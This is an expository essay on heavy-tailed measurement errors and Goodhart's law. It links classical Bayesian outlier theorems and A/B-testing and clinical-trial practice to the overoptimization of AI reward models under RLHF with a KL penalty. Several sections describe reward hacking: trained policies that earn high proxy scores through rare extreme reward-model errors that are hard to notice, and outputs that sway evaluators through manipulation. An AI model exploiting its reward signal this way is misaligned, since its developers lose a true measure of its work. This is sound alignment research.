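A test that shows a gain of exactly 4 points has only a 1.5% chance of being misconfigured, and the new page is probably a real improvement. But of all the tests that show a gain of 4 points or more, 67% are misconfigured. Few genuine tests show gains that large, while almost half of the misconfigured ones do, and most of those show gains far above 4. If a company launched every page with a measured gain above 3 points, its average real gain would be 1.37 points. Launching only the pages with measured gains between 3 and 5 would raise that average to 1.73.

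When the company knows the distributions, the posterior for a single score is therefore more useful than the average above a threshold, because the company can use it to decide which scores to choose. The average above a threshold is what a company gets if it trusts the ranking and keeps everything above the threshold.

### What the older theorems already implied

Neither the 2023 posts nor the 2024 paper cites Dawid, O'Hagan or Pericchi. Both rely on a textbook by Foss, Korshunov and Zachary for the mathematics of heavy tails. In *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, Thomas and Kwa acknowledge that the textbook contains many similar results, but say they had not seen their own elsewhere. That is fair for the exact statements, since the statisticians studied single observations instead of thresholds. But O'Hagan and Pericchi had reviewed a large literature on the same equation eleven years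 before the posts, and Andrade and Omey had already used subexponential distributions in that literature. Cunningham's essay refers to de Finetti and to O'Hagan and Pericchi but doesn't discuss Goodhart's law.

Dawid's theorem deserves to be called a precursor of Theorem 5, because someone who knew it in 1973 could have shown in a few lines that when true values are normally distributed and errors are Cauchy, selecting for high scores eventually yields no more true value than choosing at random. By 2007, they could also have given the right margin for Student t distributions without adapting Dawid's proof.

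Thomas and Kwa's theorems also cover errors with no smooth density, such as the whole-number errors in the example. Theorem 5 gives the result for the mean under a single condition on the two tails, for every subexponential error, and Theorem 6 does the same for every error with a sufficiently light tail. The largest change, though, is in what the limit means for the person using it. De Finetti and Dawid wanted an estimate that an absurd measurement couldn't ruin, so for them a return to the prior was a success, but it means that a developer who generated a million outputs to find an excellent one gained nothing from the search.

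A statistician chooses the densities f and g as part of a model, and can make an estimate more robust by giving the errors a heavier tail. For the developer, however, f describes the mistakes that a particular reward model makes on a particular set of outputs. The developer might select less aggressively after assuming a heavier tail, but that assumption wouldn't change how good any of the outputs are.

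## Where the comparison with AI optimization stops

Dawid's theorem and Theorem 5 both assume that the true value V and the error X are independent. That assumption is often reasonable for a thermometer, since whatever makes it fail usually has little to do with the temperature. It is less reasonable for a reward model, whose errors depend on features of the output that may also affect its quality. The comparison also leaves out that developers search for high scores instead of just reading a score and drawing a conclusion, and that training changes which outputs the AI system produces.

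### When errors depend on quality

In a review of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, the first of Thomas and Kwa's 2023 posts, Vanessa Kosoy objected to the independence assumption. People choose a proxy because it tracks their goal in ordinary circumstances, and they worry about Goodhart's law because the proxy may not track the goal elsewhere. Smiling faces ordinarily indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world with far more inanimate replicas of people than real ones. An expert can usually judge a research proposal, but perhaps not one that contains superhumanly clever manipulation. Kosoy did not expect such failures to behave like independent noise. They are extremal in Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, whereas the theorems concern the regressional form.

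Leo Gao, lead author of the 2022 study of reward model overoptimization, commented that catastrophic Goodhart seemed much more likely to come from dependent errors than from independent heavy-tailed errors.

Thomas and Kwa conceded in the post that independence fails in real life. They expected complicated plans to have larger effects, good or bad, and to be harder to evaluate, so V and X would both vary more. In reply to a critic, Thomas agreed that independence was a strong assumption but expected similar results to hold under a much weaker one. Thomas and Kwa also defended independence as a toy model. Some features of a plan raise its rating because they make the plan better, while others, such as sophisticated words and an optimistic tone, raise the rating without improving the plan. If the two kinds vary separately, V and X are independent.

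The assumption cannot be weakened to require only that the error averages zero at every level of V and always has a light tail. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is standard normal and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, but exactly zero otherwise. An extreme score then almost always comes from an ordinary V with a large error, because outputs with V above 1 have no error to raise their scores.

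Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the mean true value in this example as 0, but it is 1. Normal errors keep shifting probability towards the top of the range from −1 to 1, so the mean is 0.57 at a threshold of 10 and 0.96 at a threshold of 100. They are still right that removing the errors from the best and worst outputs makes the scores more accurate overall but makes extreme selection much less useful. If every output had errors with a standard deviation of 2, the means at those thresholds would be about 2 and 20, and the mean would grow without limit as the threshold rose.

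### Errors of different sizes

One reader of the 2023 post objected to the word "catastrophic" because, under independence, selection never does worse on average than chance. The reader also worried that an AI company might take the theorem as reassurance. The authors replied that they meant the word to echo "catastrophic forgetting", the machine learning term for a model losing one skill while learning another. They added that a very capable system could still be dangerous even if it were no better than its starting point.

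Without independence, selection can do worse than chance even if the scores are unbiased. Andrade and O'Hagan's analysis of scale parameters helps to show when. Suppose that

U = V + SX

where X is independent of both V and S, but the scale S, which sets the typical size of an output's error, may depend on V. Let the chance that X exceeds y fall like y^(−d). An output with true value v and scale s passes the threshold t if X is at least (t − v)/s. For large t, the chance of this is about s^d times the chance that X exceeds t. That last chance is the same for every output, so it cancels when we take the average. If V and S are bounded, or their extreme values are rare enough, then

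E[V | U ≥ t] → E[S^d V] / E[S^d]

The limit is the average of V weighted by S^d. The same factor appears in Andrade and O'Hagan's partial rejection, where an extreme score makes larger scales more probable. If S gives no information about V, the factor cancels and the mean of V returns to its ordinary value. But if outputs with large errors tend to be bad, evidence of a large scale is also evidence of low V.

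Suppose that half the outputs have V = 1 and S = 1, while the other half have V = −1 and S = 3, and that X is a Student t with d = 2. The weights S^d are 1 and 9, so the limit is

(1 × 1 + 9 × (−1)) / (1 + 9) = −0.8

although the average over all outputs is 0. The errors are symmetric around zero in both halves. At finite thresholds, the means are:

| Threshold t | Share of selected outputs with V = −1 | Mean true value |
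|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.34 |
| 1 | 36% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.00 |
| 5 | 76% | −0.52 |
| 10 | 85% | −0.69 |
| 100 | 90% | −0.79 |

A low threshold helps because the good outputs start 2 points ahead. At higher thresholds, this lead matters less than the size of the errors, and errors that are typically three times as large reach a distant threshold nine times as often.

Lighter tails make the result in this example worse. With d = 4 the limit is −0.98. With normal errors it is −1, because as the threshold rises, the probability that an error with a standard deviation of 3 reaches it becomes arbitrarily many times larger than the probability for an error with a standard deviation of 1. If the normal errors had the same standard deviation in both halves, the limit would be +1. So light tails can give the worst possible result when errors are not independent, even though they protect the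 developer when errors are.

The unreliable outputs can also be rare. If only one output in 1,000 has V = −1, but the errors on those outputs are 100 times as large as on the rest, the average V is 0.998 and the limit with d = 2 is −0.82. This is close to Kosoy's objection, because the proxy is good nearly everywhere but the outputs chosen under strong selection come mostly from the small region where it is not.

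Dependence between S and V does not always lower the limit. The limit equals the ordinary mean of V plus the covariance of S^d and V divided by the mean of S^d, so it would be +0.8 in the example if the good outputs had the larger errors. In the case that Thomas and Kwa described, complicated plans have larger errors and also larger effects, both good and bad. If those effects are symmetric, the covariance is zero and the limit equals the ordinary mean, provided that V is still rarely extreme.

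Another reader proposed elliptical distributions, which arise, for example, when V and X are both normal but share one unknown scale. If their variances are equal at every scale, the expected true value given a score of u is always u/2, and it stays u/2 after averaging over the scale, however heavy the tails become. The authors doubted that errors and true values would rise together like this. They thought a feature that makes people approve irrationally was more likely to be one the search had optimized for that purpose than one that also had a huge effect on V.

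Some indirect evidence favours Gao's view. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have light-tailed scores, which suggests light-tailed errors. If those errors were independent, weakening the penalty in training should raise the true value without limit, but the 2022 study found that optimizing small reward models too far lowers it. Kwa and colleagues think the discrepancy arises because the errors are not independent. They also mention that the 2022 study's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the models they tested. Nobody has yet separated these explanations.

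### Picking the highest score

A statistician usually comes across a surprising thermometer reading without looking for it, but a developer who keeps the best of 1,000 outputs has searched for a high score. It seems natural to lower the estimate further to account for that search. Suppose that three options are all worth 0 and our estimates have independent standard normal errors. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so we should expect to be disappointed by the option we choose, even though each estimate is unbiased. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this problem the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis.

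A Bayesian with the right prior needs no extra deduction for having picked the highest score. Dawid examined this apparent paradox in "Selection Paradoxes of Bayesian Inference" (1994). Once we know all the scores, being told which is the highest gives us no new information. If the outputs are independent and we know the densities g and f, the posterior for the winner would be the same without the other 999. The prior has already lowered the estimate. With standard normal g and f, for instance, the posterior mean is half the score for every output, highest or not. Smith and Winkler therefore recommended choosing by the posterior mean, which removes the expected disappointment if the model is right.

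If the prior is wrong, the error shows up when the developer selects outputs by score. Suppose that V and X are both standard normal, but the developer believes that V has a standard deviation of 3 and so multiplies every score by 0.9 instead of 0.5. For an output picked at random, the estimate is right on average, because the scores and the true values average zero. But the highest of 1,000 scores averages about 4.6, so the developer expects a true value of 4.1 and gets 2.3 on average.

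A mistake about the tail is far worse. If the errors are Cauchy but the developer thinks they are standard normal, the highest of 1,000 scores is typically about 460. The developer then expects a true value of 230, but the average true value for such a score is about 0.004.

Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, withdrew its advice to "just use Bayes" in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). He wrote that the usual argument assumes that the prior is objectively correct, or at least realizable, meaning that one of the hypotheses it considers is true. An AI system is a small part of the world it models, so its hypotheses are likely to leave something out. A Bayesian whose hypotheses are all false can keep making the same kind of mistake even after seeing a lot of evidence.

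Demski thought calibrated estimates would deal better with regressional Goodhart. He meant estimates that nobody could improve by systematically raising or lowering them according to their size. One can test for this by comparing estimates with outcomes, but he noted that the test reveals little about extreme values that have rarely been seen. A developer who checks 10,000 random outputs will have about ten examples from the top 0.1% of scores, and probably none as high as the best of a million outputs, which is the range the tail theorems are about.

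Demski also doubted that spreading belief over many possible goals would make strong optimization safe, since an average of imperfect goals is another imperfect goal. A system that gives 50% probability to a goal of making paperclips and 50% to a goal of making staples has no particular reason to make both, and may fill the world with whichever is easier to make. More generally, he argued, the true goal may get no consideration if its weight is below one half, because an outcome that is terrible by that goal might be good enough by all the others.

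Stuart Armstrong, whose proposal Demski was answering, agreed that realizability was necessary. He hoped to secure it by defining a person's preferences as the output of a specified procedure, so that the correct answer would automatically be among the hypotheses. He also argued that the weight of one half matters only if the true goal is roughly linear in resources. Even a small weight can protect something essential if its absence causes a steep loss. Demski replied that extra information of this kind would reduce the problem, but it was unclear whether it could eliminate the problem. They disagree partly about whether people have exact preferences for such a procedure to find.

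### Training with a penalty

Thomas and Kwa's 2023 theorems treat optimization as conditioning on a high score. But developers also use the score to train the system through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which can favour some high-scoring outputs over others for reasons unrelated to the score. One commenter objected to using conditioning as the default model of training. Thomas and Kwa replied that it was a reasonable first guess because, in the 2022 study, the true value had risen and fallen at the same relative rate under both methods.

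The first three theorems in Kwa and colleagues' 2024 paper do not need that guess. They concern a policy, meaning the probabilities with which a system produces each possible output, and compare it with the policy of the base model that training started from. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the trained policy P and the base policy Q give an output y the probabilities P(y) and Q(y), then

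D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log[P(y)/Q(y)]

where the sum is over all outputs. RLHF commonly maximizes the average score minus β times this divergence. The penalty is there to keep the system near the outputs on which the reward model is reliable.

Theorem 1 shows that the penalty can fail. If the base model's scores have a heavy tail and a finite mean, then for any target M and any tolerance ε, some distribution has a mean score above M and a divergence from the base model below ε. Theorem 3 extends this to language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The result carries over because the score depends only on the finished text, and suitable token probabilities can produce any distribution of texts.

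With a heavy tail, a policy can reach a high expected score with little divergence from the base model, because the divergence depends on the logarithm of how rare an output was under that model. Suppose the policy gives outputs scoring above t a total probability of c/t and otherwise behaves almost exactly like the base model. This adds about c or more to the average score, since each of those outputs scores at least t. If the base model exceeds t with probability F̄(t), the divergence is at most about (c/t) log[1/F̄(t)]. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any positive multiple of t, so the divergence goes to 0 as t grows, while the gain remains. With an exponential tail the divergence tends to a constant, and with a normal tail it grows without limit.

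For example, if the base model's scores follow a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a policy that gives 1% of its probability to scores above 1,000 raises the average by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 from the base model. A policy that gives 0.001% to scores above a million also raises the average by about 15, but with a divergence of only 0.0003. If the scores were standard normal, raising the average by 15 would require a divergence of at least 112.5.

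By Theorem 2, if the true value V has a light tail under the base model, a policy with a small divergence from that model cannot raise the mean of V by much. Together the theorems imply that a policy can have an enormous average score while its outputs are on average no better than the base model's. They could be worse, because the argument limits only improvement. Kwa points out in *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a 2024 post on these results, that the mean of V could even go to minus infinity if V is heavy-tailed too.

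The outlier literature contains no earlier version of these theorems. Dawid and O'Hagan asked what a person should believe about V after seeing U, and they answered with a posterior. Theorem 1 establishes, without a posterior, that a policy with certain properties exists. Its proof uses only the distribution of the scores, so V and X need not be independent. The tail also need not be flat or subexponential. For example, the error equal to 2^n with probability 2/3^n satisfies the conditions of Theorem 1 because its tail is heavy and its mean is finite, even though it gave no limit in the exercise from *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*.

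Such a policy exists, but training may not find it. With heavy-tailed scores, the penalized objective has no maximum, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both keep growing, which might allow V to grow as well. They are more worried about developers who hold the divergence near a fixed value. Once the average score is large, a system trained this way can gain more by making rare errors more extreme than by improving its ordinary outputs. The change could also be hard to notice, because in the example with a probability of 0.001%, only one output in 100,000 would show it.

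Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that would let a policy get high scores from Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, with little divergence. They did not find any. A policy that used the best sequence from the search 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 and would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it does not rule out better ones.

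Other penalties grow large when a policy uses this trick. The chi-squared divergence averages the square of P/Q under the base model, so it grows quickly when a policy makes a very rare output much more common. In the Student t example, it is about 90,000 for the policy that uses scores above 1,000 and 90 million for the one that uses scores above a million. In a later author comment, *When is Goodhart catastrophic* cites a 2025 theorem by Cassidy Laidlaw, which bounds the gap between proxy and true reward when the two are sufficiently correlated and the chi-squared divergence is limited. The comment describes this penalty as restrictive, because the trained system cannot become exponentially more likely than the base model to do anything. The penalty may therefore be useful only if the base model is already capable.

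*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a similar result for the Rényi divergences, which also penalize large ratios more heavily than KL does. A fixed limit on the divergence bounds the average reward. The theorem assumes sub-Weibull tails, which include heavy tails like e^(−√y) but exclude power laws, so it does not cover the Student t. For the KL penalty, *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for imperfect models with light-tailed noise and leaves heavy-tailed errors to future work.

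A limit on the average reward does not ensure that the reward comes from V. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) divides the reward into true acceptability and a spurious part, and shows that the effect of RLHF depends on how the spurious part varies with the true one. In one simple case, RLHF lowers the rate of acceptable outputs even though the reward looked predictive in training.

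The same thing happens in the earlier example with two kinds of output if the errors are normal. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each output's probability by a constant times e^(U/β). Averaging over the errors multiplies the probability of outputs with true value V and scale S by a factor proportional to

e^(V/β + S²/(2β²))

If S were the same for all outputs, the second term would cancel and training would favour the good ones at any β. With S = 1 for the good outputs and S = 3 for the bad ones, the mean true value peaks at 0.12 when β = 4, then falls to 0 at β = 2 and −0.76 at β = 1. Any penalty weaker than β = 2 makes the system worse than the base model, even though the scores are unbiased and positively correlated with V, and their errors have light tails.

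## What practitioners learned from heavy-tailed models

The theorems assume something about the tail of the error X, and only data can show whether the assumption is reasonable. One way to check is to compare repeated measurements of the same quantity, which differ only in their errors. Bailey (2016) did this in *Not Normal* with about 41,000 published measurements of 3,200 quantities, taken from nuclear physics, particle physics, medicine, and studies in which several laboratories measured the same thing.

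### How often measurements disagree

Each quantity had at least five measurements with stated uncertainties. Bailey paired up the measurements of each quantity and divided the gap between them by their combined uncertainty. For scores u₁ and u₂ with standard uncertainties s₁ and s₂, this gives

z = |u₁ − u₂| / √(s₁² + s₂²)

If the errors are normal and the stated uncertainties are right, z should exceed 5 about once in 1.8 million pairs, but for measurements from different laboratories it exceeded 5 about once in eight pairs.

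| Measurements | z above 3 | z above 5 | z above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 23% | 12% | 4.2% |
| Nuclear physics | 8.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Particle physics | 7.5% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Medical trials | 7.4% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Normal errors | 0.27% | 0.00006% | about 10⁻²¹% |

Bailey tried many curves, and Student t distributions with d between about 2 and 3 fitted best by far. The table is roughly consistent with this. Far out in a Student t, doubling the distance divides the chance of exceeding it by 2^d. When the distance doubled from 5 to 10, the chance fell by a factor of about 3 for the laboratories and 7 for the medical trials, which corresponds to d between 1.5 and 2.7.

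The medical figures are the hardest to interpret because trials of the same drug enrol different patients, so V may differ between trials and some of the disagreement may be real. The laboratory comparisons don't have this problem. The laboratories measured the same sample or standard without knowing the others' results or what the answer should be, yet they disagreed most. Even when national laboratories compared important measurement standards, 6% of the gaps exceeded 5.

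Some of these large values of z probably come from laboratories that understated their uncertainty. If the stated uncertainties are wrong by varying amounts, z has a heavy tail even when every error is normal, as in de Finetti's model. For a reader who has only the published number and its stated uncertainty, it makes little difference whether the experiment or the uncertainty was wrong.

Collecting more data doesn't remove all of these errors. For the first five years of the Large Electron Positron collider near Geneva, nobody considered how local trains might affect measurements of the mass of the Z boson, a subatomic particle. Physicists then found that current leaking from the electric railway flowed through the collider's vacuum pipe and disturbed its magnets. Scientists look for such problems by changing the conditions of a measurement, but Bailey points out that they can never change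 everything.

### Small effects with a fat tail

In web page tests, the true effects may also have a heavy tail. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) asked how a company should divide a limited number of users among many ideas. They found that a few large tests are best if the tail of V is not too fat. If it is very fat, the company should try more ideas, possibly with fewer users each. They described the tail they found at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, as extremely fat, and so recommended running more, smaller tests.

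A rough calculation shows why the tail matters. Suppose that launching an untested idea loses money on average, so the company launches only after a convincing result. With n users, the sampling error has a standard deviation proportional to 1/√n, and a small test can detect only effects several times that size. Call this threshold y. If the chance that V exceeds y falls like y^(−d′), the expected gain from effects above y is proportional to

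y × y^(−d′) = y^(1−d′)

Since y is roughly proportional to n^(−1/2), the gain from one test grows roughly like n^((d′−1)/2). Splitting the users of one test between two ideas therefore multiplies the total gain by about 1.4 when d′ = 2 and by about 0.7 when d′ = 4. At d′ = 3, splitting makes little difference.

A fat tail doesn't make every large measured effect credible. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes to web pages typically have effects below 1%, and rarely above 2% or 3%. In thousands of Bing experiments, effects were rarely above 0.3%. When typical effects are this small, their distribution can have a fat tail and still make an effect of 50% very unlikely.

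Kohavi and colleagues were therefore sceptical of a 2023 study that found that rounding the corners of a button raised the click rate by 55%. The study had 919 visits, with 32 clicks on the square button and 53 on the rounded one. They repeated the comparison on three websites with about seven million users in total and measured increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%. Their combined estimate was 0.21%, which they could not distinguish from zero.

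A Bayesian could have predicted most of this disappointment from the original study. Suppose half of all true effects are within 0.5% of zero. Given the study's data, a normal prior of that width implies an expected increase of about 0.05%, while a Cauchy prior of the same width implies about 2%. Most of the 2% comes from a 6% chance that the true effect is above 10%. Even a very heavy-tailed prior sharply shrinks the estimated 55% increase, because the estimate is only about twice its standard error. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) likewise recommends shrinking estimates aggressively when they are small relative to their standard errors.

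In a large test, sampling error is not a plausible explanation for a huge effect. If one of the three large tests had measured an increase of 55%, the Cauchy prior would have barely shrunk the estimate, assuming the model included only sampling error. But a programming mistake can also produce a measurement that large. The Wikimedia Foundation once tested rounded corners on its request for donations and measured a fall of 15%. Its staff found this implausible and consulted a statistician, who noticed that the software had not divided visitors equally and that the share in the treatment group had varied between 50% and 100%.

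The uneven split was evidence about X that did not depend on the measured effect. Many testing platforms now check for uneven splits automatically. These checks thin the tail of the error distribution, so surprising results that pass them are more credible.

Practitioners still disagree about how common large effects are. *Better Priors for Bayesian Analysis of A/B Testing* (2026) describes a prior under which only one experiment in 100 should have an effect larger than 20%, but such results appeared more often. Some had fairly small standard errors, so sampling error could not fully explain them. The post suggests a mixture in which most changes have small effects and a few have large ones. Undetected faults could also explain the large results, since a standard error doesn't measure them.

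Running many small tests also produces more false discoveries, and *Ranking by Lifts* (2024) points out that Azevedo and colleagues did not consider this. According to Kohavi and colleagues, about 10% of ideas succeed at a typical company. At that rate, if tests have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, 22% of their statistically significant gains are false. If smaller tests reduced that chance to 20%, 53% would be false. A company could use small tests to find promising ideas and then repeat the best ones with many more users. Few ideas would reach the second stage, so it would add relatively little testing.

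### Historical data in clinical trials

A clinical trial usually compares a new treatment with a control, such as a placebo. If earlier trials used the same control, researchers can use those results as a prior and recruit fewer control patients. But the control patients in the new trial may differ from the earlier ones. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi (2009) proposed using priors with heavy tails, such as the Cauchy, and Schmidli and colleagues (2014) proposed mixing the historical prior with a much vaguer one. Both methods give the historical data less weight when the new data conflict with them.

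An invented trial shows how the mixture works. Suppose earlier trials suggest a 25% response rate among control patients, and we count that evidence as equivalent to data from 100 patients in the new trial. We give 90% of the weight to this historical prior and 10% to a prior that treats every response rate as equally likely. The new trial has 40 control patients.

| Responders out of 40 | Observed rate | Estimate, historical prior alone | Estimate, mixture | Weight on the historical prior |
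|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 98% |
| 15 | 37.5% | 29% | 29% | 93% |
| 20 | 50% | 32% | 43% | 41% |
| 25 | 62.5% | 36% | 62% | 0.7% |

The weights change through Bayes' theorem. The historical prior predicts about 10 responders and gives 25 responders a probability of 1 in 52,000. The vague prior gives every number from 0 to 40 the same probability, 1 in 41. A result of 25 is therefore about 1,300 times as likely under the vague prior, which easily outweighs the initial weights of 90% on the historical prior and 10% on the vague one.

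The mixture gives the least protection against moderate conflict. With 15 responders, the estimate is still 29%, about 8 points below the observed rate of 37.5%. If the true response rate has risen to 37.5%, the researchers will underestimate it and overestimate the benefit of the new treatment. With 20 responders, the posterior has two peaks, and the estimate of 43% falls between them.

The initial weight matters most in these intermediate cases. With 20 responders, starting with 99% on the historical prior would leave 88% on it, while starting with 50% would leave only 7%. Researchers who set the weight after seeing the result could choose almost any answer between the two extremes, so they should set it beforehand.

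### Outliers in regression

Statisticians often want to know how one quantity changes with another, such as reaction time with age. The simplest model of this is a straight line plus an error for each point. Gagnon (2025), in *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models*, generated 20 points around a line with slope 1, at horizontal positions 1 to 20, then moved the last point steadily upwards.

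With normal errors, the estimated slope rose without limit as the last point moved up. Raising that point by 70 adds about 1 to the slope, enough to double it. With Student t errors, the line did not keep following the outlier. Gagnon proved a limiting result of this kind for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors, including every Student t. Earlier proofs were long because they allowed almost any prior. Gagnon's is much shorter because it assumes light-tailed priors, such as the normal prior many analysts already use.

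Student t errors protect the regression line less well against outliers whose predictor values are also extreme, because such a point has to lie further above or below the trend before the model rejects it. When the scale s of the errors is unknown, each rejected outlier also leaves the factor of s^d described earlier in the likelihood.

A still heavier tail removes the trace. Alain Desgagné introduced the log-Pareto-tailed normal distribution in 2015. Its density matches the standard normal in the middle, and far out it is proportional to

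1 / (|x| (log |x|)^c), with c greater than 1

If h is this density, then as u grows,

[h(u/s)/s] / h(u) = (log u / (log u − log s))^c → 1

The limit is 1 instead of s^d, so the model rejects an outlier completely.

That limit can be a long way off. Gagnon and Desgagné (2026), in *Reconciliating Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers*, analysed how long rats took to go through a box after different numbers of electric shocks. A few points were far above the line through the rest. With normal errors, the estimated line started at 10.0 and fell by 0.57 per shock. With log-Pareto-tailed errors, the outliers still had considerable influence.

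Gagnon and Desgagné compared these results with Tukey's biweight, a popular non-Bayesian method. If a point's distance from the line is r, measured in units of the error scale, the biweight gives it a weight of (1 − (r/c)²)², or 0 if r is greater than c. The usual choice, c = 4.685, gives 95% of the precision of a normal model when the errors are normal. A Student t with d = 5 still gives a weight of 0.2 to a point at distance 5, and its weights never reach 0. On the rat data, the biweight line passed through most of the points. A Bayesian version of the biweight gave a line that started at 7.9 and fell by 0.41 per shock, close to the normal model's line with the outliers removed.

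Gagnon and Desgagné were surprised that Student t errors with d near 1 gave similar results to the biweight, although their tails become lighter than log-Pareto tails at very large distances. For one common version of the log-Pareto-tailed normal, the chance of an error larger than 10 in either direction is about 0.1%, compared with 6% for the Cauchy. Its chance of an error beyond a given distance is higher than the Cauchy's only when that distance exceeds about 75,000. Gagnon and Desgagné also tried much heavier log-Pareto tails, with little effect. Because the total area under a density must be 1, extra probability at enormous distances leaves less for the moderate distances where real outliers usually are.

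The biweight avoids this trade-off because it doesn't correspond to a probability distribution. Its implied error density falls until distance c and is constant beyond it, so the area under it is infinite. Bayes' theorem can still give a usable posterior if the prior is an ordinary distribution. Gagnon and Desgagné justify this with a generalized form of Bayesian analysis that replaces the error density with a measure of how badly each value fits.

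Such a flat tail would have made Dawid's proof very short. The biweight's implied density peaks at e^(c²/6), or about 39, times its constant level. For any score, the likelihood ratio between two true values is therefore at most 39, and k(v) is never above 39. Any proper prior, including one with a Cauchy tail, then meets Dawid's main condition.

None of these methods determines whether a straight line was the right model. Many of the highest rat times came after few shocks, and Gagnon and Desgagné note that the trend might be curved there. The points the biweight ignores could then be the best evidence of the curve. Gagnon and Desgagné suggest treating the robust line as a reason to investigate further, perhaps with a model that allows for a curve and for errors of different sizes.

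### When the prior is the outlier

An analyst's prior for a regression slope can also be wrong. Gagnon (2023), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, distinguished a prior that is centred in the wrong place from one that is much too narrow. In an example of the second problem, 100 observations suggest a coefficient of 0.5, but the prior is centred on 0 and is narrow enough to carry the weight of 225 observations. With normal distributions, the posterior mean is 0.15, which fits neither the data nor the prior.

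A Student t prior handles a badly placed centre fairly well, although the misplacement still has some effect on the estimated scale of the errors. It doesn't handle extreme overconfidence. Far from the centre, its density is proportional to the scale raised to the power d, the degrees of freedom, so with d = 4, halving the scale makes the density at a distant value 16 times smaller. A narrow enough prior therefore outweighs the data however heavy its tail is, and log-Pareto tails have the same problem. Gagnon solved it with a prior that is normal in the middle and constant further out, like the density implied by the biweight.

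The solution assumes the data are right. Someone who thinks either the data or the prior could be badly wrong still has to decide which to trust more.

### What robustness costs

Anscombe compared rules for rejecting outliers to insurance policies. The comparison also fits models with heavy-tailed errors, which lose some precision when the errors are really normal. In large samples with unknown scale, a model with Student t errors then needs about 9% more measurements to match the precision of a model with normal errors if the t distribution has 5 degrees of freedom, 18% more if it has 3, and 67% more if it has 1.

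The loss of efficiency can be worth accepting. If the errors follow a Student t with d = 3, the ordinary average needs twice as many measurements as the best method for the same precision. With d = 2, which is within the range of Bailey's results, the errors have infinite variance and the average does much worse.

These drawbacks make d hard to choose. Gagnon considers d = 4 a good compromise for priors because the distribution then has heavy tails but still resembles the normal. Analysts may avoid values near 1 because of the lost precision, though such values worked best among the Student t models for the rat data. Bailey's figures suggest d of 2 or 3 for comparing published results, but they don't show which d suits the errors within a single experiment. Estimating d from the data is difficult when there are only a few extreme points.

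Heavy tails also make the calculations slower. A normal model often has an exact formula for its posterior, while a Student t model usually needs a simulation that samples plausible values of the unknowns. If the posterior has several peaks, the simulation may sample around one and miss the others. An analyst can run it from several starting points and check that the answers agree, but this check becomes less reliable as the number of unknowns grows.

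### Gaps since 2012

O'Hagan and Pericchi warned in 2012 that the theory came nowhere near covering models as complex as those in routine use. Most results concerned a single unknown value, or a value and a scale. An analyst could put Student t distributions throughout a complicated model and hope it would reject outliers, but usually no theorem guaranteed that it would.

Statisticians have since filled some of these gaps. Gagnon lists results for linear regression and for generalized linear models, which extend regression to outcomes such as counts. There are also results for models of the time until something fails, and for Student t processes, which describe unknown curves. Log-Pareto tails now make it possible to reject outliers completely even when the scale is unknown.

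Most of these theorems still cover one kind of model at a time, and they describe what happens as the outliers move infinitely far away. The rat example shows that such limits can reveal little about a small dataset with many outliers at moderate distances. The 2023 results assume that the data are trustworthy and treat the prior for each coefficient separately, so priors that link the coefficients need a different analysis. Gagnon's 2025 theorem assumes that the prior agrees with most of the data. Gagnon expects similar results when the data contain outliers and the prior is also wrong, but leaves that case to future work.

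Hierarchical models, in which one level of unknowns determines the prior for another, are harder to make robust. In the baseball data, for example, an analyst may have to estimate both each player's ability and how much ability varies between players. Pericchi and Perez found that giving ability a heavy-tailed distribution wasn't enough to make such a model robust. They also had to replace the usual prior for the amount of variation with a heavier-tailed one. With both changes, the model's 80% prediction interval for Roberto Clemente included his actual average for the rest of the season, while the usual model's interval did not.

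## Modelling uncertainty about an AI system's reward

A developer who knew the densities g and f would have no reason to choose among outputs by their scores. The developer wants true value, so the natural quantity to maximize is the expected true value given the score:

m(u) = E[V | U = u]

We call m(u) the corrected score. It usually discounts the raw score. In *Updating Toward the Signal*, Chambers and Healy show that if the prior and the error density are both symmetric with a single peak, the corrected score lies between the prior mean and the raw score. This result covers every combination of normal, double exponential and Student t distributions centred on 0. These models differ in how the discount changes as the score rises, which determines whether the correction changes the developer's choice.

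### When the correction changes the ranking

Suppose one evaluator scores a batch of outputs from the same system. If the corrected score m(u) rises with the score u, the same output ranks highest on both, so the correction doesn't change which output the developer picks.

The economist Paul Milgrom worked out when this happens for every possible prior. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, called one signal more favourable than another if it shifts the posterior towards higher values whatever the prior was. He proved that this is true exactly when the more favourable signal gives stronger support to the higher of any two true values. For a score U = V + X and true values v′ > v, the support is the ratio

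f(u − v′) / f(u − v)

and a higher score is always better news if this ratio rises with u.

As u increases, the logarithm of the ratio changes at a rate equal to the slope of log f at u − v′ minus its slope at u − v. Because u − v′ is further to the left, this difference is never negative if f is log-concave, meaning that the slope of log f never increases from left to right. The normal density is log-concave. The double exponential is only just log-concave, so the corrected score levels off for high scores instead of falling. The Student t is not log-concave, because its tail is log-convex beyond a distance of √d from its centre.

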